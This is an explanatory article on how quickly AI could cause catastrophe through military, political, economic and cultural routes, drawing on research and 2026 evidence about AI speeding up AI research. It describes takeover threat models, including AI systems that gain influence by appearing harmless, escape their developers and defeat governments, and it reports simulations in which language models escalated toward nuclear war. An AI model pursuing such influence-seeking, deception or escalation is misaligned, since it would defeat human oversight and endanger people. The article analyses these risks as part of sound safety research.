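# How fast AI could lead to catastrophe: military, political, economic and cultural routes compared

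## What a route to catastrophe is and how its speed is measured

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that developing or using AI could cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, through Alan Turing's 1950 warning that intelligent machines might eventually take control, to the philosophers and computer scientists who made it a research subject after 2000. Most of that later literature described a sudden event, in which a machine far more capable than people escapes their control and defeats them before they can respond. A second scenario has since gained ground, in which people gradually hand over their work and decisions to AI until they can no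 longer take them back. Other writers doubt both scenarios and expect societies to adapt to AI or resist it as the harms become apparent.

Part of this disagreement is about speed. Sudden catastrophes seem to call for preparation in advance, but slow ones often don't leave time to watch and correct either. Explaining why requires some definitions.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

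*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) counts harm as catastrophic once it reaches the scale of several million deaths or severely disrupts the global social and political order. An existential catastrophe is narrower and means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. In *Existential Risks*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style regime lasting a decade as endurable, meaning that humanity could eventually recover from them. A ten-year dictatorship or a war that killed tens of millions might therefore not be an existential catastrophe, while a permanent loss of potential could be one even if nobody died.

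Disempowerment is the main candidate for a catastrophe that doesn't have to begin with deaths. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines people as disempowered when they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. In relative disempowerment, the human share of influence shrinks but people stay well off, perhaps living on dividends or a basic income. The economy booms but increasingly serves ends no person chose. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

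Kulveit and colleagues count even the relative kind as an enormous loss of potential, which is a value judgement as much as a forecast. Someone who thinks a comfortable but powerless humanity has lost little will date the catastrophe from the absolute stage, which would presumably come later, and so will call the same process slower.

### Four kinds of route

A route is a chain of causes that leads from the development or use of AI to catastrophe. Chin divides such chains into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For example, the hazard could be a model capable of helping with biological weapons, the event could be the release of a pathogen, and the consequence could be mass death.

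Military routes involve armed force. AI might draw states into a war they would otherwise have avoided, or give someone weapons that nobody else can resist. Political routes involve the state. A small group might use AI to seize it, or governments might slowly stop depending on their citizens. Economic routes involve work and income, as AI replaces the labour that gives most people their livelihood and bargaining power. Cultural routes involve beliefs and values. AI systems might write, recommend and converse so much that ideas can thrive without benefiting the people who hold them. Kasirzadeh analyses the economic, political and military systems but not culture, while Kulveit and colleagues cover the economy, culture and states, and treat armed force mainly as something states possess. The four categories used here combine the two lists.

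Routes through the same part of society can differ in who ends up in control. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control over humanity's future against human wishes. The usual explanation is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In power concentration, a few people hold control, rather than everyone losing it. Bostrom imagined a small group that controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and forms a world government. Gradual disempowerment is the incremental loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in them. It can happen without AI systems rebelling or a small group plotting to take power. Each of these outcomes could come about through more than one of the four domains.

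### Four measures of speed

People who call a route "fast" may be referring to any of four quantities. The first is the start date, when the process begins. The second is the point of no return, after which no available action would prevent the catastrophe. The third is the warning time, the interval between the first recognisable signs of the route and the point of no return. The fourth is the time until the harm is complete.

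The time a catastrophe takes to do its damage can differ greatly from the time people have to prevent it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a decline takes thirty years to do its full damage but becomes irreversible at the end of year two, and that a careful observer could recognise the first signs after eighteen months. That leaves six months to act. Now suppose that a war destroys civilisation in a single day, in year fifteen of an arms race whose danger has been plain since year five. If the war could have been prevented until it began, people had about ten years to act, even though the destruction itself was much faster.

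| | Thirty-year decline | One-day war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process starts | Year 0 | Year 0 |
| First recognisable signs | Year 1.5 | Year 5 |
| Point of no return | Year 2 | Year 15 |
| Harm complete | Year 30 | Year 15 |
| Warning time | 6 months | 10 years |
| Latest start for a remedy that takes 3 years | 1 year before the process starts | Year 12 |

The decline takes far longer to hurt anyone, yet it gives only one-twentieth as much warning as the war. The last row adds the lead time, which is the time between starting work on an intervention and the intervention taking effect. Waiting for the first signs works only if the lead time is no longer than the warning time. If the intervention takes three years, a government that waits for signs of the war has seven years to spare, but one that waits for signs of the decline finishes two and a half years too late. The same condition applies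 to deferring, which means leaving a problem until people understand it better or AI can help with it. Deferring is safe as long as work starts at least one full lead time before the point of no return.

Warning time can also be zero, if the first clear signs appear after the outcome has locked in. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), described how this might happen in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He pictured people delegating the world's work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system they have built could stop them from dismantling it. Eventually nobody can reverse the changes, because nearly all of the "people" doing anything in the world are AI systems that do not want them reversed. The changes could become irreversible without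 any visible harm beforehand.

The point of no return is the hardest of the four quantities to pin down. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates the moment when everybody dies from the moment when humanity has essentially no way out, and concedes that the second is at least partly a continuum. He thinks it possible that the second moment has already passed, with the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that anyone can download, because humanity may have no escape left that it is "plausibly willing to take". He offers no evidence that it has passed and says only that he cannot rule it out. His wording loosens the definition by excluding escapes that governments could carry out but never will. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore put the point of no return years apart because they disagree about whether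 to count such escapes.

For many abrupt events, forecasters can give only a hazard rate, not a date. The hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A war with a constant hazard rate of 1% a year has about a 26% chance of occurring within thirty years (1 − 0.99³⁰), and the average wait for it is a century. Such a war could still start next week, and it would move fast once it began.

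### Bangs, whimpers and accumulation

The idea that AI or other technology might cause a slow catastrophe dates from the start of the modern literature on existential risk. Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four categories. A "bang" is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches the more advanced stage it might have reached. In a "shriek", it reaches that stage only in some narrow and undesirable form. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything people value. The whimper he took most seriously was an evolutionary one, in which competition selects for whatever reproduces and spreads, and what people care about gradually disappears.

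Bostrom added that a whimper might take a long time to play out and still matter for policy now, because near-term choices may determine whether civilisation sets out on a course that inevitably leads to one. He thought that stopping the process once it was under way could be difficult or impossible, so the only feasible protection may be to prevent it from starting. The thirty-year decline follows the same pattern, though Bostrom was thinking of far longer time spans. He presented early lock-in as a possibility and did not estimate how likely it is.

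Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, applied the same pair of words to machine learning. His whimper starts from the fact that trial and error works well on goals that are easy to measure and poorly on others. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to get a voter to choose a candidate than to help the voter work out whom to choose. Machine learning widens that gap. Companies, police forces and legislatures pursue measurable proxies for their goals with growing power, and for a while people notice the failures and patch them. Then the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to patch, the patching is automated, and millions of systems optimising for simple targets together resist attempts at large reforms. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while.

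The bang in Christiano's account comes from AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Early on, they gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Once society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together, these AI systems have less reason to behave. He expects the breakdown to come in a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures set off others.

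Christiano presents these as compatible. Over-reliance on automation builds up during the whimper, and a "rapid phase transition" can then end it. Such a route is slow for most of its course and abrupt at the end, so whether it counts as fast depends on when one starts measuring. He adds that if people are good at catching small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, which may be what it takes to provoke a serious response. He argues all of this from how optimisation works in general, and says himself that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true as described.

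Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the risk of catastrophe through one abrupt, overwhelming event caused by advanced AI. The standard illustration is a superintelligent system told to make paperclips, which takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Accumulative risk is the risk of catastrophe through many smaller harms that weaken society until a trigger causes collapse. Kasirzadeh says the two differ in their causes. In the decisive case, a single source of disruption reaches every part of society and nothing counteracts it. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage some part of society, the damages worsen one another, and society becomes less able to recover. Her example, set in 2040, ends when a cyberattack on power grids sets off a collapse. Her diagram contrasting the two cases has a time axis without units, and she says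 the timing is uncertain. "Accumulative" therefore describes how a catastrophe comes about without implying how many years it takes.

Her analogies show how easily the two get mixed up. She compares accumulation to climate change, where emissions that each seem minor add up to a large total, and to the build-up of nuclear arsenals, where each addition slightly raises the danger of war. Yet she also quotes a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts the small risk of sudden catastrophe from nuclear weapons with the gradual, continuous process of climate change. Both uses are correct, because the arsenals took decades to accumulate but a war fought with them could be over very quickly. Whether nuclear war is a fast or a slow danger therefore depends on whether the question is about the build-up or the war.

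One objection to the accumulative hypothesis is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of earlier civilisations. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that harm can spread across the world quickly, but the world survived it, so it is not evidence that an interconnected society would fail to recover. The claim that accumulated harms can do permanent damage remains the weak point of the hypothesis.

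### Disempowerment without a breakdown

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a slow route to catastrophe in which nothing has to collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to survive. Voting and consumer choice also keep institutions responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters at least as much, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it. If AI can do the work more cheaply, every organisation has a reason to use less human labour and judgement, and those that hold back lose to their rivals. Institutions that no longer need people can then drift away from what people want, even though each AI system does exactly as its owner asks. The claim is hard to test because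 no past society has run without human labour.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to notice than accumulative risk, in which fraud and instability visibly increase and trust declines. Output may rise and public services may improve for years during gradual disempowerment, so the ordinary signs of trouble would not give much warning.

### Calendar time, AI time and the meaning of "gradual"

All the intervals above are in calendar years, which may be a poor unit for a process that AI systems carry out. A system that works through problems ten times as fast as a person does a decade of human thinking in a year, and one that works a thousand times as fast does a millennium's worth. A two-year warning would then give a legislature two years to deliberate, while the AI systems it was trying to regulate could do 20 or 2,000 years' worth of thinking. Many copies of a system can also work at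 once, which adds to the effect. An intelligence explosion, meaning rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research, would increase both the speed and the number of copies during the warning period. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to supervise closely, and they worry that culture could change faster than people can learn to resist its harmful products.

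Faster machine thinking would not, however, speed up every step a thousandfold. Developers can spend computing power on better thinking instead of faster thinking, and may well do so for the decisions that matter most. Events may also depend more on how many decisions people or machines make than on how fast they make each one. The number of decisions has grown enormously with population and wealth, and wars do not seem to have become more frequent to match, although there have been too few large wars for the record to prove much. Many steps would also take as long as they do now, because factories take time to build and elections follow their own schedule. Each step of a route can be classed by whether it is limited by computation, physical work or people, and only the steps limited by computation are likely to shrink dramatically. Laws and treaties are limited almost entirely by people,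 so a remedy that relies on them would still take years even if the danger speeds up.

For the same reason, a "gradual" process can be short. The word distinguishes it from a sudden takeover, and Mowshowitz points out that it may take only a few years. He reports an estimate by the writer Benjamin Todd that disempowerment could happen over five to ten years, but thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes a researcher who posts as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control one to five years away and extinction ten to twenty years away, with the delay due to the difficulty of robotics. Taken at face value, those figures imply that people would live for another five to nineteen years after irrecoverably losing control. They are informal judgements from early 2025, not based on a published model, and another researcher, Andrew Critch, has given different dates for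 a similar process.

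## How fast AI could improve, and the case of sudden AI takeover

Estimates like Davidad's depend on how fast AI improves, as does the speed of every other route. Companies can't replace most of their workers until AI can do most of the work, and generals have little reason to delegate to AI that makes poor decisions. Faster progress gets AI to both levels of ability sooner and can shorten warning times. In its *Technical primer* of November 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that capabilities could advance faster than anyone can measure them or test safeguards.

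Sudden AI takeover is the extreme case, and its plausibility depends largely on whether AI can speed up AI research, and for how long.

### The software feedback loop

AI companies already use AI to write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, although people still set the priorities and judge the results. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) consider what happens if AI takes over more of this work. Better AI would find better algorithms, training data and techniques, which would produce still better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop, and it can run on the chips that companies already own.

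The loop doesn't have to accelerate. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, the first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, but the second manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, and progress starts slowing almost at once. For rapid progress to last, each of many successive doublings of research effort has to at least double performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think software has usually met this standard, and they put the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even.

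Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the idea into a condition that researchers could check against data. They start from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method reaches the same capability with half the training computation. Efficiency affects the pace of further discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier to find, and better algorithms make AI more capable, which makes it more useful as a researcher. Cunningham and colleagues express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

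direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4 and the part in brackets is 0.5. When algorithms get 1% better, the pace of discovery rises by only 0.9%, so progress continues but its percentage growth rate falls. If AI then becomes more useful to researchers and the bracketed part rises to 0.8, the total is 1.2 and the growth rate climbs. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found a direct effect well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. An accelerating loop would therefore need a substantial contribution from AI.

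Automating all of AI research wouldn't guarantee that contribution. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion, but automated researchers could run into diminishing returns just as people do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement with a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In that model, a company can cross this threshold before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can also be fast below it, so visible acceleration is an unreliable warning sign.

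### What could stall the loop

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If experiments limit progress, a million extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips. Better thinking might let them learn more from each experiment, but nobody knows how far this can make up for limited computing. One study tried to estimate this from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but its results were inconclusive. A shortage of good data, or of human judgement about which projects deserve attention, could also slow progress.

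Even a strong feedback loop could produce only what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using 50 units of computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another tenfold improvement cuts it to 50.5, a reduction of just 8%, because the process that AI can't improve still needs 50. Some components also have a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed.

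AI progress could also speed up in only some areas. AI might become superb at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the answer quickly, without improving much at jobs where success is harder to verify. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of acceleration to benefit much of coding and mathematics but to affect the wider economy unevenly. That only partly eases concern about takeover, because coding skill carries over to breaking into computers.

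### Chips, robots and a century in a decade

Two other loops involve construction and manufacturing, so they should start more slowly than a software loop that runs on existing machines. In the hardware loop, AI helps design better chips or earns the money to buy more of them, and the extra computing power produces better AI. In the industrial loop, robots build more robots, factories and power plants.

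MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could nevertheless compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In 2025, they estimated that the computing power available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running it was improving tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability to grow 25-fold a year. This growth matters little while AI contributes little to research, but once AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, it largely determines how fast total research effort grows.

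They then estimate how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in ten years, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating one another's work. It would have to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Even their conservative scenario assumes faster growth than this, with no software feedback loop and no further growth in training runs. In that scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold every year, or roughly ten million-fold over the decade.

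An obvious objection is that drug trials and particle accelerators don't run faster when more researchers think about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that simulations can replace some experiments, that AI could design the rest far better, and that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if other fields lag. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a huge margin. But that figure is an assumption. If research needs thinking and experiments in nearly fixed proportions, a ten million-fold increase in thinking alone might achieve very little. An average across fields can also mislead, since a century of progress in mathematics would not equip an army.

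They expect the industrial loop to start gradually, because people would have to build the first capable robots. They compare the dexterity of general-purpose robots in 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person. Growth could become explosive once robots can do nearly all the physical work of making more robots.

People would have to make decisions fast enough to keep up with all of this. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

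### What a sudden takeover requires

For AI systems to take over suddenly, they would first have to become much more capable than the people and other AI systems that might stop them. They would have to be misaligned, and their developers would have to miss the problem or fail to fix it. They would also need access to the outside world, which they could get by being deployed or by escaping. Then they would need a way to defeat or paralyse governments and their armies, perhaps through cyberattacks, biological weapons, captured drones or human accomplices. To survive without people, they would need robots to keep power stations and chip factories running.

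These steps may take different lengths of time. In the classic story, a single system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, which leaves no time to repair it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, allows more time. Its AI systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligent around the end of that year. In the version that ends badly, company researchers find signs that autumn that their best system is misaligned, but an oversight committee decides to keep using it. The AI systems then spend more than two years gaining trust and building a robot economy before they kill nearly everyone in 2030. People lose their last realistic chance to prevent this within about a year of the first superhuman programmer, and most of the delay before the killing is the time it takes to build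 things in the physical world.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric framework, a 2023 model of AI progress, describes a slower and more continuous path. As computing power and algorithms improve, AI can do a growing share of cognitive work, including designing better chips and better AI. Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them, and probably less than another year to reach superintelligence. Companies hand large parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants, and no single system suddenly leaves the rest behind. A takeover would come from systems that already hold much of the power they need.

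Gradual progress would give people time to study misbehaving systems and repair them. A slow takeover could therefore happen only if people kept deploying AI despite repeated warnings, whether because the systems were profitable or because rivals wouldn't stop. A sudden takeover could happen without people ignoring warnings, but it would require a very large jump in capability, so evidence that AI improves smoothly counts against the classic story of sudden takeover. That evidence doesn't show whether companies and governments would use the extra time well.

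### Evidence from 2026

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the longer record. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

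Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration in three of four capability measures. The likely cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their performance made a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as that of other models. A new training method can apparently speed up progress a great deal without automated researchers, so acceleration alone doesn't prove that a feedback loop has begun.

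More direct evidence comes from the work AI does inside the companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing the work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. OpenAI estimated in its *Research acceleration* update that the success rate of AI agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded on 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are the companies' own numbers, and they measure the share of tasks that AI can do, which can rise much faster than the pace of progress.

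Anthropic had earlier reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since superseded that finding. After eleven weeks of examining internal data and interviewing employees, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main calculation, in which Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Taken literally, that means AI supplied nearly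 ten months of the roughly one extra year of progress made since October 2025.

The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.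 Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual, although METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The employees' own estimates show how AI can speed up individual tasks much more than the work of a whole company. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. But even if they were accurate, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

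Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. A model would cross it if progress reached twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI was plausibly the cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If so, they crossed it months before the public learned of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

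None of this shows that the loop can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues, writing in September, calculated that it could if each one-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated an actual gain of about 9%, though they say the gain has been growing and both figures are rough. Their result is compatible with METR's, because they calculated what it would take for progress to keep accelerating if the supply of chips and researchers stopped growing, and at Anthropic that supply was still growing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the technical literature, likewise found systems that improve themselves in limited settings but no proof of reliably accelerating self-improvement.

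AI already seems to be speeding up research at one leading company, probably by a lot, but there is still no evidence of a runaway loop. The measured gain has been growing, so an estimate from September could be out of date within months.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Forecasters who look at the same evidence predict very different dates. Cotra calculates that, by naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts events several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* and notes that METR's own staff had not expected a substantial speed-up. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would probably match humanity's combined research effort within two decades, and possibly well within one.

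Toby Ord is more doubtful. In July 2026, before METR's assessment, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. He considers an intelligence explosion unlikely but credible, and wouldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

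Much of the gap comes from different views of what AI research still needs. Ord thinks that if the remaining work is mostly trying small tweaks and keeping whatever helps, current systems may be able to do it, and progress could be explosive. If it takes rare new ideas as important as neural networks, current systems haven't yet shown that they can produce them. METR's figures strengthen the case for fast progress through small improvements, which benchmarks capture, but they provide little evidence about whether AI can produce the rare ideas.

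Forecasters also mean different things by "advanced AI". Two people can both expect AI to match human researchers by 2028, yet one may think science will then move a hundred times faster while the other expects only a modest improvement. Ord adds a further delay between intelligence and competence. He compares a new superintelligent system to a brilliant recent graduate, who would still make a poor chief executive of Apple. He guesses that reaching a senior level could take anywhere from six months to twenty years, depending on the job, and firms may be slow to adopt AI in any case. This lag would delay the replacement of workers more than it would delay a takeover, because an AI system that can break into computer networks doesn't need a chief executive's skills to take control.

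## Military routes, from escalation in minutes to armies built over years

Governments could start a catastrophic war with AI that stays under human control and works exactly as they intended. If armed forces let machines answer attacks, a crisis could become a war within minutes or days. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might attack first, after months or years of growing fear. Replacing soldiers with machines would take years or decades, because companies have to build the machines and armies have to reorganise around them.

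Such a war could be a catastrophe without being an existential one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically cause extinction, because people live in many places and some could adapt. Anyone who claims that an AI-driven war would permanently ruin humanity's prospects has to explain why the survivors couldn't recover. Research on AI and war mostly deals with how the fighting might start, so it supports the claim that AI could lead to war but not that the damage would be permanent.

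### How a crisis could speed up

Before an armed force responds to an apparent attack, people usually have to interpret the sensor data, pass on the warning and decide what to do. Each step takes time but gives someone a chance to notice a mistake. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

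Suppose two independent checks each catch 90% of false alarms. One false alarm in a hundred gets past both. If there is time for just one check, one in ten gets through. A commander who drops a check to save ten minutes may therefore make an accidental attack ten times as likely.

Two rivals could both end up automating the decision to strike even if neither wants to. If one side's machines can strike within seconds, the other may lose its weapons while it waits for human approval, so it has a reason to automate too. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which governments show toughness by programming "red lines" into fleets of drones. One violation triggers a counterattack, which crosses a red line on the other side, and so on. Leaders who try to reverse the process look weak at home, and the fighting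 spreads until almost everyone is dead. The story illustrates a mechanism but provides no evidence of how likely it is, and it explains only briefly why leaders would keep such rules running after the first clashes went wrong.

AI could also give leaders more time. If a system interprets satellite data in one minute instead of ten, they have nine extra minutes to think. A country whose missile submarines would survive a surprise attack also doesn't have to fire at the first warning. Automation is most dangerous where a first strike could destroy a country's forces, because its commanders will be tempted to launch sooner instead of using the extra minutes to think.

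### The flash crash as an analogy

People who worry about a "flash war" often compare it to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* identifies the trigger as an investor's use of a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as other people traded more.

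High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, then began passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. But they bought only about 200 more than they sold, so they added almost no real demand. According to Kevin Drum (2010), a columnist at Mother Jones, a five-second trading pause at 2:45:28 apparently stabilised prices. Nobody intended the crash, and the programs followed their rules. Two automated armies might get into a similar loop, with each side's response setting off the other's.

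A war would be harder to stop than a market crash. A trading pause works because the exchange handles every order, but nobody can pause two armies at once. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* explains that regulators responded to the crash with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a security when its price moves too sharply. Regulators could impose these on every trader, whereas rival states would have to agree on a military equivalent and trust each other to use it. A crash can also end on its own because low prices eventually attract buyers, but casualties in a war tend to bring retaliation.

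Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Traders had given their programs full authority to buy and sell, but most weapons still need a person's approval. An intercontinental missile also takes about half an hour to reach its target, and ships can take days. Only cyberattacks could approach the speed of electronic trading. In 2014, the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described a secret American program, MonsterMind, that could answer cyberattacks without human involvement. But to kill millions of people, a fight between computer networks would have to spread to physical weapons or disable something like a power grid for a long time.

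### Who decides on nuclear use

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have promised in some form that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). These commitments are a serious obstacle to a nuclear flash war, because no chain of automated responses could launch the weapons of a state that keeps its promise.

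These commitments still leave a lot of room for AI. Officials could use it to judge whether an attack is under way, draw up options and predict how an enemy would respond. A president with ten minutes to decide and a single AI-written assessment would have formal control but little chance to question the advice. The commitments also don't cover conventional forces or cyberattacks, so automated forces could start a conventional war that leaves leaders facing a nuclear decision hours later, with little time left for diplomacy.

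### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied how AI might behave in such a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*). Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

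Every model escalated at the start, even in simulations that began without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant move back towards peace. Some runs became more than 50% more aggressive in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one, and GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2% of its actions in the neutral scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so about 7% of the time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, and that no existing method can verify that an advanced model won't choose catastrophic escalation.

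One objection is that real users would give their models better instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about ways to calm the situation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57%, and making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. These are large reductions from simple changes, but the model still escalated somewhat over the 14 days. The instruction that reduced escalation was only fifty words long, and a government that wants to look tough can presumably make a model more aggressive just as easily.

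Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used more recent models and, in most games, set two different ones against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement, and neither side could see the other's choice until it had made its own.

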